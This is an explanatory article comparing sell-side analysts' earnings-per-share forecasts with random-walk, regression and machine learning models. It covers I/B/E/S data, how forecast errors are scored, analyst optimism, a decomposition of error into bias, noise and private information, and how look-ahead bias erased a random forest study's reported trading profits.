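# Machine and analyst earnings forecasts: what the record says about automating expert judgment

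## What do analysts forecast, and how are the forecasts scored?

A sell-side analyst works for a broker or bank and studies a group of listed companies, usually in one industry, publishing forecasts and recommendations on them for investors. A buy-side analyst does similar work inside a fund, for the fund's own use. Since the 1970s, commercial databases have stored sell-side forecasts with their dates and the results that companies later announced. For almost as long, researchers have used these data to compare analysts with statistical models, and lately with machine learning and large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text.

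Most of the comparisons concern earnings per share (EPS), a company's profit divided by its number of shares. An analyst typically forecasts EPS for the coming quarters and the next two or three years, using a spreadsheet of the company's sales, costs, tax and share count. The analyst also publishes a target price, which is the price they expect the share to reach, usually within twelve months, and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. A model that picks better shares than analysts' recommendations do does not necessarily forecast earnings better, and several well-known results concern only share prices.

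Investors seldom buy an EPS forecast by itself. Funds that value an analyst's work pay the broker through trading commissions or research fees, and that work includes industry knowledge and introductions to executives as well as numbers. When four accounting professors surveyed 365 sell-side analysts, 81.5% named hedge funds as their most important clients, and fewer than a quarter said the accuracy and timeliness of their earnings forecasts mattered a great deal to their pay, according to the columnist Jason Zweig. So for many analysts, the forecasts that researchers score are a by-product of the job.

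### The I/B/E/S database

The usual source of analysts' forecasts is the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System (I/B/E/S), now owned by the data company LSEG. Its US data start in 1976 and its international data in 1987. It covers more than 22,000 active companies, with estimates from over 18,000 analysts at about 950 firms, according to LSEG's *Broker Estimates*.

Researchers use two versions of the data. The detail file lists each forecast separately with its date. According to an I/B/E/S user guide, every analyst and broker has a unique identification number, so researchers can track an analyst's accuracy even after a change of employer. The summary file contains periodic snapshots of the consensus, which is the mean or median of all current forecasts for one company and period. A consensus can be stale because it may average a forecast from yesterday with one from two months ago. A model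 run today can use newer information than an old consensus reflects, so careful studies match the dates when comparing them.

### Errors, bias and noise

The forecast error is the actual earnings per share (EPS) minus the forecast, usually divided by the share price. If a company with a $50 share price reports EPS of $2.00, an analyst who forecast $2.20 has an error of −0.4%, and a model that forecast $1.90 has an error of 0.2%.

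| | Forecast | Actual minus forecast | Error as % of price | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | $2.20 | −$0.20 | −0.4% | 0.16 |
| Model | $1.90 | +$0.10 | +0.2% | 0.04 |

The analyst's forecast was too high, which gives a negative error, and the model's was too low. Dividing by price makes large and small companies comparable. Dividing by earnings would be more natural, but it doesn't work for companies that earn almost nothing or lose money. However, the same miss is a larger percentage of a lower share price, so shares that have fallen weigh more heavily in the average. The analyst's 20-cent miss, for example, would count as 0.8% on a $25 share.

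Errors also depend on the horizon, the time between the forecast and the announcement of the result. A forecast made a year ahead is exposed to far more unknown events than one made the week before, so an accuracy figure means little without its horizon.

The commonest summary is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors over many companies. Squaring punishes large misses: the analyst's error in the example is twice the model's and costs four times as much. The measure also splits into parts. Write the actual result as A = m + u, where m is the best forecast that the information of the day allowed and u is the effect of later events. Write the forecast as F = m + b + n, where b is bias, an error in a predictable direction, and n is noise, random scatter unrelated to the outcome. If n and u average zero and are independent of each other, then

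MSE = b² + Var(n) + Var(u).

The split matters because each part needs a different treatment. Anyone who knows the bias can subtract it. Averaging many forecasts cancels much of the noise, which is one reason the consensus usually beats a single analyst. Only waiting removes u, so machines have no advantage there. Bias can also vary across firms. Forecasts that are right on average may still be too high for young loss-making firms and too low for steady profitable ones, and a model can learn such a pattern from past errors.

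Some studies instead report the share of forecasts beaten, the percentage of cases in which the model's forecast is closer to the actual figure than the analysts' forecast. This measure and MSE can rank the model and the analysts differently. Suppose a model errs by 0.1% of price on six companies where analysts err by 0.2%, and by 1% on four companies where analysts err by 0.5%. The model is closer in 60% of cases, yet its MSE is more than three times the analysts' (0.41 against 0.12). The share of forecasts beaten therefore doesn't by itself show whose forecasts would have served an investor better.

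### Why forecasts start high and end low

Analysts lean optimistic. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, examined annual EPS forecasts for US companies from 2012 to 2019, about 460,000 observations from 2,810 analysts, as a side study to their work on venture capital. The average forecast was too high, and the excess shrank as the announcement came nearer. (They subtract the actual from the forecast, so optimism is a positive number in their charts.)

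Analysts' early forecasts tend to be too high, but by the time a company announces its quarterly result, the consensus is usually low enough to beat. Researchers call this decline the walk-down. Of the S&P 500 companies that had reported third-quarter results by early November 2026, 84% beat the consensus, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). The ten-year average is 76%, according to the data company FactSet (2026). If the consensus sat in the middle of the likely outcomes, about half would beat it. Forecasts can be too optimistic on average even when most companies beat them, because a few companies with heavy losses can drag down the average while most of the others beat the consensus by a few cents.

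Strong profits can reverse the usual drift. In spring 2026, according to a headline in FactSet's *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Revenue Growth Since 2022* (2026), analysts made their largest increases in quarterly EPS estimates in five years. Even so, 86% of the companies that had reported for the second quarter beat the estimates, and aggregate earnings were 29.2% above them.

Access to management explains part of the pattern. Executives like forecasts to be high early on, when they support the share price, and low just before results are announced. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts who moved from optimism to pessimism forecast more accurately and were less likely to lose their jobs. The effect was stronger where insiders were selling heavily and where earnings were hard to predict. Ke and Yu interpret this as analysts trading favourable forecasts for management's private information. If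 so, deliberate bias can make later forecasts more accurate. The trade continued after 2000, when the US rule Regulation Fair Disclosure barred companies from giving material information to selected investors. According to a Temple University summary of the analyst survey, private conversations with managers remained important after the rule.

Banking business gave analysts a second motive for optimism. A bank that sells a company's new shares wants a high price for them, and during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s some banks used their analysts to win this business. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000 and recorded who moved to a more or less prestigious house. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up. With accuracy held constant, analysts who often forecast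 above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. For analysts covering companies whose shares their own house had underwritten, accuracy mattered less to these moves and optimism mattered more.

US regulators responded in 2003 with a settlement that required the banks involved, eventually twelve, to keep research separate from investment banking. In *Time to Move On*, Cook, the head of the industry's self-regulator FINRA, describes the rules that now cover all firms: bankers may not review draft research or influence analysts' pay, and analysts may not solicit banking business. With those rules in place, the SEC announced in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that it had consented to end what remained of the settlement. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that the general rules, unlike the settlement, do not require a chaperone for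 every contact between analysts and bankers. Cook is defending rules that his own organisation wrote, but the evidence from forecasts suggests that banking was never the only influence on analysts. Ke and Yu's result holds for brokers with and without a banking arm, and the optimism that Knicker and colleagues measured dates from a decade after the settlement.

Optimism can also arise without any incentive to flatter. An analyst with a low opinion of a company may stop covering it, which leaves the pessimistic forecast out of the database. Some psychologists and economists also point to overconfidence. Hong and Kubik mention both explanations, along with a survey of about 30 investment professionals, who favoured conflicts of interest as the cause.

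### Why the contest favours analysts

Companies can, to a degree, adjust their reported earnings to meet analysts' forecasts. Accounting rules leave managers to estimate bad debts, warranty costs and the life of equipment, and to time some sales and expenses. A company can also buy back shares to spread its profit over fewer of them. A chief financial officer who is two cents a share short of the consensus therefore has ways to make up the difference. Companies have a reason to avoid missing the consensus. Over the past five years, shares of companies that missed fell by an average of 3.1% between two days before the results and two days after, according to FactSet figures reported by MarketWatch.

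Suppose the company in the example had been heading for earnings of $2.15 a share, five cents below the consensus of $2.20, and its managers raised reported earnings to match the consensus. The analysts' error would be zero, while a model that forecast $2.15, which was correct before that increase, would have an error of 0.1% of price. Each such case gives analysts a small advantage, mostly at short horizons, when managers treat the consensus as a target.

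The scoring method gives analysts a second advantage. The "actual" figure in I/B/E/S often differs from the profit in the company's accounts. LSEG's *IBES Actuals* explains that the database adjusts reported results to the basis most contributing analysts use, removing unusual or one-time items. If a company earns $1.70 after a $0.30 restructuring charge that most analysts ignore, the recorded actual is $2.00. The adjustment is reasonable because it scores analysts on the quantity they were forecasting. But a model trained on the official accounts forecasts a different quantity, so some of its apparent error is only a mismatch of definitions.

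### How researchers train and test a model

A machine forecast comes from a model fitted to past data. The researcher collects many past cases, each with the facts known at the time (last year's EPS, profit margins, the share price, interest rates) and the EPS that followed. The simplest model, a linear regression, gives each fact a fixed weight, and the software chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error on the past cases.

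A random forest captures thresholds and combinations of facts that a regression misses. It is built from decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no splits such as "was last year's EPS above $1?" and then "did the share price fall by more than 10%?". Each case ends in a small group of similar past cases, and the tree's forecast is the average outcome of that group. A single deep tree fits chance patterns in its data, so the software grows hundreds or thousands of trees, each on a random sample of the cases and with a random selection of the facts available at each split, and averages their forecasts. The trees err in different directions, so much of their noise cancels, as it does in a consensus of analysts. A forest cannot forecast an outcome outside the range of its past data, because every forecast is an average of past outcomes.

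A flexible enough model can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still forecast badly. A fair test is out-of-sample, meaning it uses data that played no part in building the model. For earnings forecasts, the test data should also come from after the training period. A researcher might fit the model on data from 1986 to 2005, forecast 2006, then refit with 2006 included and forecast 2007, and so on.

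Look-ahead bias occurs when a test gives the model information that did not exist at the forecast date. This can easily happen by accident. If a company's fiscal year ends in December and its accounts appear in late February, a January forecast that uses those accounts is biased. Companies also restate old accounts, and many databases keep only the corrected version. A researcher may also try fifty combinations of settings and report the one that did best on the test years. Even one variable containing later information can be enough to distort the results, since the software will find and use whatever predicts the outcome. An error of this kind overturned a prominent random forest study.

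### The record as evidence on expert judgment

Unlike most experts, analysts leave a long record of dated numerical forecasts. There are millions of them, each analyst can be tracked over time, and companies later announce the actual earnings. A model can also forecast the same earnings for the same date. This volume permits tests that would be hopeless with most other experts. Knicker and colleagues tested whether some analysts are reliably better than others. For each company, year and horizon, they shuffled the errors at random among the analysts who covered it, then compared the real spread of analyst accuracy with the shuffled one. The two spreads were similar, and the most accurate analysts did slightly worse than the top analysts in the shuffled data.

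Their test, however, has little power to detect modest skill. It measures errors relative to earnings, so a few companies with tiny profits can dominate an analyst's average error, and it covers only companies with at least ten analysts, where forecasts bunch together. Hong and Kubik cite Stickel (1992), who found that the analysts whom money managers vote best in their industry forecast more accurately. Whether or not some analysts are more skilled, the consensus is harder for a machine to beat than the typical individual analyst.

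An analyst's published forecast may also differ from what the analyst believes. The magazine CFO reported on a study of analysts who included good news in their target prices but left it out of their EPS forecasts. When an analyst raised the target price, the likelihood that the company would beat the analyst's quarterly forecast rose by as much as 4.2%. A model that is more accurate than the published EPS forecast may therefore be using information the analyst already had, which makes that result weaker evidence against the analyst's judgment.

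The database's coverage leans towards larger companies. The vendor adds and removes old forecasts, so two researchers who download the same years at different times can get different histories. Some contributors are now robo-analysts, firms that produce research largely by software, so the forecasts compared with machine forecasts are not all human. The SEC has also proposed letting US companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, a change that four Wharton professors criticised in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Researchers would have half as many results a year to score for each company that took the option.

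## Why do analysts win at short horizons and lose at long ones?

The simplest alternative to an analyst's forecast is the random walk, which predicts that this year's EPS will equal last year's. By the late 1970s most accounting researchers agreed that annual earnings behave much like a random walk. Models that used growth trends or long earnings histories rarely did better, even though the random walk needs only one past number. To measure how share prices react to earnings news, researchers needed an estimate of what investors had expected, so they tested whether analysts or formulas like this one supplied the better estimate.

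### The early contests

Brown and Rozeff (1978), in *The Superiority of Analyst Forecasts as Measures of Expectations*, compared analysts with three time-series models, which forecast a company's earnings from its own past earnings. They tested forecasts for 50 companies from 1972 to 1975, one to five quarters ahead, and each model needed 20 years of quarterly results. The analysts' errors were significantly smaller. Brown and Rozeff had a reason to expect this, because investors buy analysts' forecasts in a free market, so the forecasts are likely to be informed. Rozeff (1983) later restated this argument, but it is weaker if clients mostly pay for other services, as the survey of analysts' pay suggests they do.

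*A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2010) collects twelve similar comparisons from the next decade. Analysts usually won, but by modest margins. Fried and Givoly (1982) studied 424 companies and found that, about eight months before the end of the fiscal year, the average error was 16.4% of actual earnings for analysts and 20.3% for the random walk. Collins and Hopwood (1980) found a smaller gap four quarters ahead, with errors of 31.7% for analysts and 32.9% for the best of four models.

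Brown, Hagerman and colleagues (1987), in *Security Analyst Superiority Relative to Univariate Time-Series Models in Forecasting Quarterly Earnings*, traced the analysts' margin to two sources. One was timing. If a company reports in February and an analyst publishes in May, the analyst can use three months of news that is missing from the data of a model fitted to the February results. The other was better use of information that was already available when the model could first have made its forecast. Only the second source reflects judgment, since rerunning the model in May on fresh data would remove the timing advantage.

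Research on time-series models then dwindled. Analysts' forecasts became the usual stand-in for investors' expectations, even for small companies and for horizons of up to five years, which earlier comparisons with the models had barely covered. A model that needs 10 or 20 years of results can be tested only on companies with that much history, so the samples consisted mainly of large, stable firms. In *A Note On Earnings Forecast Source Superiority*, however, a time-series model was more accurate than Value Line Investment Survey analysts for 35–41% of a sample of small firms.

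### The random walk at longer horizons

Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2012) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *A Re-Examination of Analysts' Superiority Over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings*. The figures below come from their 2010 draft, which covers 10,919 companies from 1983 to 2008 and 844,643 monthly consensus forecasts of the coming year's EPS, with somewhat fewer for the second and third years. For each month before an announcement, they subtracted the analysts' absolute error from the random walk's and divided the difference by the share price, so a positive number means analysts were more accurate.

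| Months before announcement | Lead over last annual EPS (% of price) | Lead over EPS of last four quarters (% of price) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.82 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 1.34 | 0.60 |
| 23 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| 24 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 35 | −0.41 | −0.26 |

The middle column uses the simplest random walk, which repeats the last full year's EPS. In the month of the announcement, that figure is a year old, while analysts have already seen three of the year's four quarters. Using the sum of the latest four quarters instead cuts the analysts' lead in that month from 2.82% to 0.62%, so more than three-quarters of their apparent advantage came from having more recent earnings data.

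Timing also explains why the analysts' lead jumps between months 11 and 12. Eleven months ahead, the random walk uses a result that has just come out. Twelve months ahead, that result isn't out yet, so the random walk uses the previous year's, although analysts already know most of the missing year. Months 11, 23 and 35 are therefore the fairest comparisons. On a $50 share, analysts lead by about 17 cents at 11 months, but the random walk leads by 7 cents at 23 months and 20 cents at 35 months.

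Bradshaw and colleagues call the 23-month gap economically trivial, and for the average company it is. But analysts could have matched the random walk by copying it, so the comparison should not be close. They departed from it mostly because they were too optimistic. The median consensus forecast was too high by 0.3% of price at 11 months, 1.0% at 23 and 1.7% at 35. The median random walk forecast was too low by about 0.5%, 0.8% and 1.1%, because earnings tend to grow. Analysts also rarely forecast a decline. At 23 months, fewer than 8% of consensus forecasts were for a fall in earnings, but two years on, earnings were below their starting level for more than a quarter of companies.

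The averages hide large differences between companies. For firms in their first year in the I/B/E/S database, the random walk was more accurate by 0.56% of price at 23 months. For firms with at least five years in it, analysts were more accurate by 0.03%. Bradshaw and colleagues also sorted the forecasts into thirds by the size of the EPS change analysts predicted. In the third with the smallest changes, analysts were more accurate at every horizon. In the third with the largest, the random walk, which forecasts no change, was more accurate by 0.61% of price at 23 months.

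In the draft, analysts did best when they forecast a fall in earnings, but the published abstract lists such forecasts among the cases where the random walk was more accurate. The results on horizon, size and age are the same in both versions.

The published paper also tests a naive extrapolation of analysts' one-year forecast. The extrapolation predicted earnings two and three years ahead more accurately than either the random walk or analysts' own forecasts for those years. So analysts had information relevant to the later years but did not use all of it in their long-range forecasts.

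Other samples give similar results. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004) found in *Experts' earning forecasts* that a no-change forecast a year ahead was less biased than analysts' forecasts and had a similar error, which suggests analysts lose their advantage earlier than Bradshaw and colleagues found. Lacina, Lee and Xu (2011) found in *An Evaluation of Financial Analysts and Naïve Methods in Forecasting Long-Term Earnings* that analysts' forecasts for the fourth and fifth years were no more accurate than a random walk, whether or not the random walk was adjusted for economic growth.

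### Regressions across companies

The random walk uses only a company's last profit, while a cross-sectional regression uses more information. The researcher fits one equation to thousands of companies at once, rather than a separate model to each company's past, so a firm needs only its latest accounts to receive a forecast. This made forecasts possible for firms that analysts did not cover. Until the early 1990s, about half of US listed companies with usable data had no one-year analyst forecast in I/B/E/S, according to Bradshaw and colleagues' draft, and about a quarter still had none in the 2000s.

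Hou, van Dijk and Zhang (2012), in *The Implied Cost of Capital*, used a regression to forecast a company's earnings up to five years ahead from its total assets, dividends, current earnings and accruals (the part of profit not yet received as cash). The regression also included indicators for companies that pay dividends and companies that make losses. They fitted it on the previous ten years of data and applied the weights to the current accounts. The forecasts were somewhat less accurate than those of analysts but much less biased, and share prices reacted more strongly to earnings surprises measured against the model's forecasts. Those properties can matter more than accuracy to a researcher who wants to know what investors expected.

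The regressions also left out information that analysts routinely use. According to *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), Hess and Lorsbach (2019) added quarterly results to a model of this type and substantially improved its accuracy at short and long horizons, but analysts were still more accurate.

In *A New Approach to Predicting Analyst Forecast Errors* (2013), Eric So used the same kind of regression to predict which analyst forecasts would be wrong, and in which direction. The older method regressed analysts' past errors on company traits, such as size or recent growth, and applied the resulting weights to new forecasts. He argued that these weights are unreliable when the traits are correlated with things the researcher cannot see, such as an analyst's private information or incentives.

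He therefore left the analysts out of the regression and forecast EPS directly from company traits, including current earnings, accruals, asset growth, dividends, share price and the book-to-market ratio. He compared this "characteristic forecast" with the consensus. If the characteristic forecast is EPS of $1.90 and the consensus is $2.20, the model predicts that the consensus is too high.

In So's study, the gap between the characteristic forecast and the analysts' forecast predicted both the analysts' errors and their later revisions. Analysts whose forecasts were above the characteristic forecast tended to lower them towards it. Share prices did not fully reflect this, and trading on the predicted errors earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what exposure to known risks explains). From this, So concluded that investors give analysts' forecasts too much weight. The regression can identify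 companies on which analysts are too high even if it is less accurate than they are overall.

### Daily data and the gain from combining

Ball and Ghysels (2018), in *Automated Earnings Forecasts*, tried to offset the analysts' timing advantage at horizons of a quarter or less, where analysts are strongest. Share prices change every day and many economic statistics come out monthly, but a company reports earnings once a quarter. An ordinary regression would either average the daily data over the quarter, which gives old news the same weight as new, or estimate a separate weight for each of roughly 63 trading days, which is too many to estimate well.

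Ball and Ghysels used mixed data sampling (MIDAS), which lets the weights follow a smooth curve:

EPS = a + b × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₃x₆₃) + error.

Here x₁ is the latest day's value and x₆₃ the oldest, and the weights w add up to one. One or two numbers set the pattern of the weights, for example a steep decline from recent days to older ones. The researcher estimates from the data how quickly news loses relevance, and can produce a new forecast whenever a new daily figure arrives.

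These automated forecasts were more accurate than the analyst consensus for smaller companies and where analysts disagreed widely, but not everywhere. Forecasts that combined the two systematically outperformed analysts alone, a result that *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* also highlights in its literature review.

Combining can help even when the model is clearly the weaker forecaster, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose analysts have an MSE of 10 and a model has an MSE of 15, that neither is biased, and that the covariance of their errors, which measures how far they miss together, is 8. The best weight on the analysts is

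(15 − 8) / (10 + 15 − 2 × 8) = 7/9,

with 2/9 on the model. The combined MSE is (10 × 15 − 8²) / 9, or about 9.6. The poorer forecast has taken 4% off the error of the better one. If the covariance were 10, the best weight on the model would be zero, because the model's errors would contain all of the analysts' errors and more.

Azevedo, Bielstein and Gerhart (2021) added analysts' forecasts as predictors in a cross-sectional regression, and their model was more accurate than earlier ones. *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that such a model cannot forecast earnings for companies that analysts don't cover.

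### Bias, noise and private information

None of these comparisons explains why the analysts' lead shrinks at longer horizons. Analysts may know less about the distant future, or they may make worse use of what they know. *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2024) separated these possibilities by splitting the accuracy gap between analysts and a model into bias, noise and the analysts' information advantage.

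Write a company's actual EPS as A = x + z + e. Here x is the best forecast that public data allow, z is the further part that analysts can see through information the model lacks, and e is the part that nobody can foresee. The three are uncorrelated. A good model forecasts x, so its error is z + e and

MSE(model) = Var(z) + Var(e).

Analysts forecast F = g + z + n, where g is their own reading of the public data and n is noise. Write B for the squared bias, the average of (x − g)². As in the earlier split of the MSE,

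MSE(analysts) = B + Var(n) + Var(e).

Subtracting one from the other removes the unforeseeable part:

MSE(analysts) − MSE(model) = B + Var(n) − Var(z).

Analysts win when their information reduces forecast error by more than their bias and noise add to it. The bias term, B, averages squared biases, so opposite biases don't cancel. If analysts' forecasts are 10 cents too high for half the companies and 10 cents too low for the rest, B is 100 squared cents.

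In the invented example below, the analysts' private information typically moves their forecast by 20 cents at both horizons. Their bias rises from 10 cents at the short horizon to 25 cents at the long one, and their noise rises from 8 cents to 18.

| Squared cents | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Information advantage, Var(z) | 400 | 400 |
| Squared bias, B | 100 | 625 |
| Noise, Var(n) | 64 | 324 |
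| Unforeseeable, Var(e) | 900 | 2,500 |
| Analysts' MSE | 1,064 | 3,449 |
| Model's MSE | 1,300 | 2,900 |
| Analysts minus model | −236 | +549 |

Analysts beat the model by 236 at one year but lose to it by 549 at three years, even though their information advantage over the model is the same at both horizons.

De Silva and Thesmar measured these quantities in real data by training one model to predict actual EPS from public data and another to predict the analysts' forecast from the same data. The difference between the two predictions is the bias. Subtracting the predicted forecast from the analysts' actual forecast leaves z + n, a mixture of information and noise. The part of this remainder that shows up in actual earnings, on average, is information. For example, if analysts forecast 10 cents more than the public data would lead them to, and earnings then average 6 cents above their own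 predicted level, 60% of the departure was information and 40% was noise.

The detailed estimates here come from the 2021 draft, which uses US companies outside finance from 1990 to 2020. The consensus is the median of forecasts that analysts issued within 45 days after the annual results. The model forecasts are also made after those results, so neither starts from outdated earnings. Errors are a percentage of the average squared EPS.

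| MSE, % of mean squared EPS | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 11.0 | 36.7 | 42.4 |
| Random walk | 20.1 | 34.9 | 35.1 |
| So's regression | 21.9 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Random forest | 15.6 | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| Random forest with analysts' forecasts added | 10.0 | 24.2 | 24.3 |

The random walk becomes more accurate than analysts at about two years. Bradshaw and colleagues found the same in a much larger set of monthly forecasts. So's regression is slightly less accurate than the random walk at one year and more accurate after that. The three-year column covers only 10,831 company-years, against 47,542 for one year, because analysts make three-year forecasts mainly for larger, older and more profitable firms. These firms are easier to forecast, so a harder sample does not explain why analysts fall further behind at longer horizons.

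These figures are from the draft's decomposition, averaged over seven machine learning methods. They are percentages of mean squared EPS, with EPS divided by the share price, so they do not add up to the gaps in the previous table.

| | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information advantage | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Squared bias | 2.4 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| Noise | 1.6 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

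Analysts' information advantage is larger than their bias and noise combined at one year, but at three years their bias alone is more than twice as large as that advantage. These estimates imply that information made up about 78% of what public data could not explain in analysts' one-year forecasts, and only 39% in their three-year forecasts. The pattern held when de Silva and Thesmar included only companies with forecasts at all three horizons.

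In the 2021 draft, analysts' information advantage was constant across horizons, but in the published 2024 paper it decays rapidly, while bias and noise still rise strongly. This revision changes the explanation for the accuracy gap between analysts and models but not its size, because the gap is measured and the decomposition only divides it up. In the invented example, the three-year gap is 549. If the information advantage were 100 instead of 400, bias and noise would have to total 649 instead of 949 to produce the same gap. Analysts would then be losing partly because they know less about the distant future, and less because of how they handle what they know.

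The draft itself contained signs that analysts' information advantage shrinks at longer horizons. Adding their forecasts to the random forest cut its error by 36% at one year, 8% at two and 3% at three. Noise accounts for some of that decline, since a model gives less weight to a noisy input, but a forecast with a large information advantage should have helped more. One of the draft's robustness checks allowed analysts to give their private information the wrong weight. In that check, the information advantage fell slightly as the horizon lengthened, and analysts appeared to put too much weight on private information at long horizons.

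The method favours the analysts in two ways. It treats only company accounts and share-price records as public data, so anything else, including a newspaper report, counts as the analysts' private information. The main estimates also assume that analysts process that information without bias.

### Why bias and noise grow with the horizon

De Silva and Thesmar found that bias and noise in analysts' forecasts grow with the horizon, and in their draft analysts also disagreed with one another more at longer horizons. Many economic models of expectations imply that bias and noise shrink instead, because they assume that forecasters sensibly fall back on a company's long-run average when they know little about its distant future.

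They propose that analysts fall back on an unreliable rough guess, or "default". In their model, the forecast is a weighted average of the best available forecast and this default, which leans towards current earnings, is somewhat optimistic and differs randomly from one forecast to another. Analysts give the default more weight as the future becomes harder to predict. The draft estimates the weight on the best forecast at 0.95 for one year, 0.85 for two and 0.78 for three. The random part of the default varied about twice as much as predictable earnings.

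The model fits the figures well, but a simpler explanation based on incentives may also fit them. Anyone can check a one-year forecast against the actual result within months. Analysts can revise a three-year forecast many times before anyone checks it, so early optimism does them little harm and may please the company's managers. Both explanations are consistent with the decline in optimism that Knicker and colleagues measured as announcements approached, and with Bradshaw and colleagues' finding that a naive extension of the one-year forecast beats the explicit two- and three-year ones. Analysts may also spend less effort on distant years, a tendency that new data sources strengthened, according to Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2024) in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*.

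Noise is harder to attribute to incentives, because random errors benefit no one. It also isn't limited to stock analysts. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, estimated that noise makes up 10–30% of the mean squared error of professional forecasters, about as much as bias. Noise also makes bias harder to study, because noise that grows with the horizon can reverse the sign of a standard test for overreaction to news.

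In de Silva and Thesmar's draft, averaging ten analysts instead of relying on one cut noise by 1.2 points of mean squared EPS at one year and 3.5 points at three. But averaging cannot remove noise common to all analysts, so even with an unlimited number of them, noise at three years would fall only from 6.5% to 3.2%. Averaging cannot remove shared optimism either. A model that takes the consensus as one input can correct for both the shared noise and the optimism, and at two years the combined random forest's error was about a third lower than the analysts'.

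## Do machine learning models beat analysts without hindsight?

De Silva and Thesmar's most accurate model was a random forest that had the analysts' own forecasts among its inputs. In *Man versus Machine Learning*, van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) reported that a similar model forecast EPS more accurately than analysts at every horizon from one quarter to two years, and that trading on the difference would have earned abnormal returns of 1.54% a month. Those returns vanished when other researchers removed a look-ahead bias. Later tests have still found models that beat analysts on EPS, but most models do not, and the best are only slightly more accurate except on small companies and distant results.

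### A random forest that reads the analysts

Van Binsbergen and colleagues made new forecasts every month from 1986 to 2019, covering more than a million company-months at each horizon. Their random forest used each company's last reported earnings, share price, recent returns and 67 financial ratios such as dividend yield. It also used four measures of the US economy as they stood at the time: unemployment and the growth of consumption, GDP and industrial production. The last input was the analysts' forecast, so the result is a combined forecast, despite the paper's title. The forest averaged the predictions of 2,000 trees, each with at most seven levels of splits and grown on a random 1% of the training cases.

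They expected this design to win because company earnings may depend on the inputs in ways that a straight line cannot describe. In their model, a company's actual EPS is

A = f(x) + g(v) + z + w + e,

where f and g are curved relationships with no linear part, and e is unforeseeable. Analysts know f(x) and w but miss g(v) and z. A linear regression can pick up z, but it misses both curves. A forest can approximate the curves, and it learns about w from the analysts' forecasts. With unlimited data, such a forest could never do worse than analysts, because it could always copy them. With limited data it can, so the question is how large the curves are in practice.

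The errors below are mean squared errors in dollars of EPS. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the error analysts would have had if someone had subtracted their average over-optimism from every forecast.

| Horizon | Analysts | Random forest | Analysts' average excess | Analysts, excess subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.081 | 0.076 | $0.028 | 0.080 |
| Two quarters | 0.102 | 0.094 | $0.053 | 0.099 |
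| Three quarters | 0.132 | 0.121 | $0.072 | 0.127 |
| One year | 0.686 | 0.670 | $0.154 | 0.662 |
| Two years | 2.009 | 1.897 | $0.384 | 1.862 |

The random forest's error was 6–8% lower than the analysts' at the quarterly horizons, 2% lower at one year and 6% lower at two years. At one and two years, subtracting the analysts' average optimism from their forecasts would have reduced the error more than the forest did. Nobody knew the exact average in advance, although earlier years would have given a rough estimate. At the quarterly horizons, where average optimism was small, the forest reduced the error more than this subtraction would have. The analysts' forecast was the forest's most important input, ahead of past earnings and the share price.

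Van Binsbergen and colleagues turned the forecasts into trades by subtracting the random forest's forecast from the analysts' and dividing by the share price. A large positive gap meant that analysts looked too optimistic. Each month they sorted companies into five groups by this gap, averaged over the available forecast horizons. Shares in the group with the smallest gap returned 1.32% a month, while shares in the group with the largest lost 0.14%. Buying the first group and selling short the other (borrowing shares to sell, in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) earned 1.46% a month. After adjustment for exposure to five standard risk factors, the abnormal return was 1.54% a month, or about 20% a year.

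They contrasted this with So's linear model, whose trading profits they found had mostly disappeared after the 2000s. They attributed the decline to hindsight. Researchers tend to choose regression variables because earlier studies have already shown that those variables predict well, so a test on the same years overstates the model's accuracy. They argued that their forest avoided this problem because it considered a broad set of variables at every date and trained only on past data. Its profits were also stable over time.

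### How the 1.54% a month disappeared

In *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) re-examined the result in the *Review of Financial Studies*, which had published the original paper. They noted that the abnormal return of 1.54% a month was much higher than studies using classical statistical methods had found, and attributed the difference to look-ahead bias. When they removed the bias, the abnormal return disappeared. Linear models forecast as accurately as the forest and earned higher trading profits. They also tried other machine learning models and combinations of models, but none reproduced the forest's original result.

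Future information can enter a design of this kind through its training cases as well as its inputs. A model trained in June 2005 can learn from an old forecast without hindsight only if the company has announced the actual earnings by then. For a two-year forecast made in November 2004, the company does not announce those earnings until early 2006.

Even a very small leak can produce large trading profits. The following example is invented and does not reconstruct the fault in the 2023 model. Suppose the consensus is $2.20 for each of five companies, and their actual EPS will be $2.00, $2.10, $2.20, $2.30 and $2.40. A leak moves the model's forecast 3% of the way from the consensus to the result, so it forecasts $2.194 for the first company and $2.206 for the last. Its errors are 3% smaller than the analysts', which lowers the MSE by about 6%, an unremarkable gain much like those in the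 table above. But the gaps between the model's forecasts and the consensus rank the five companies perfectly by how far their earnings will beat or miss the consensus. A trader who follows this ranking sells every company that will miss and buys every company that will beat.

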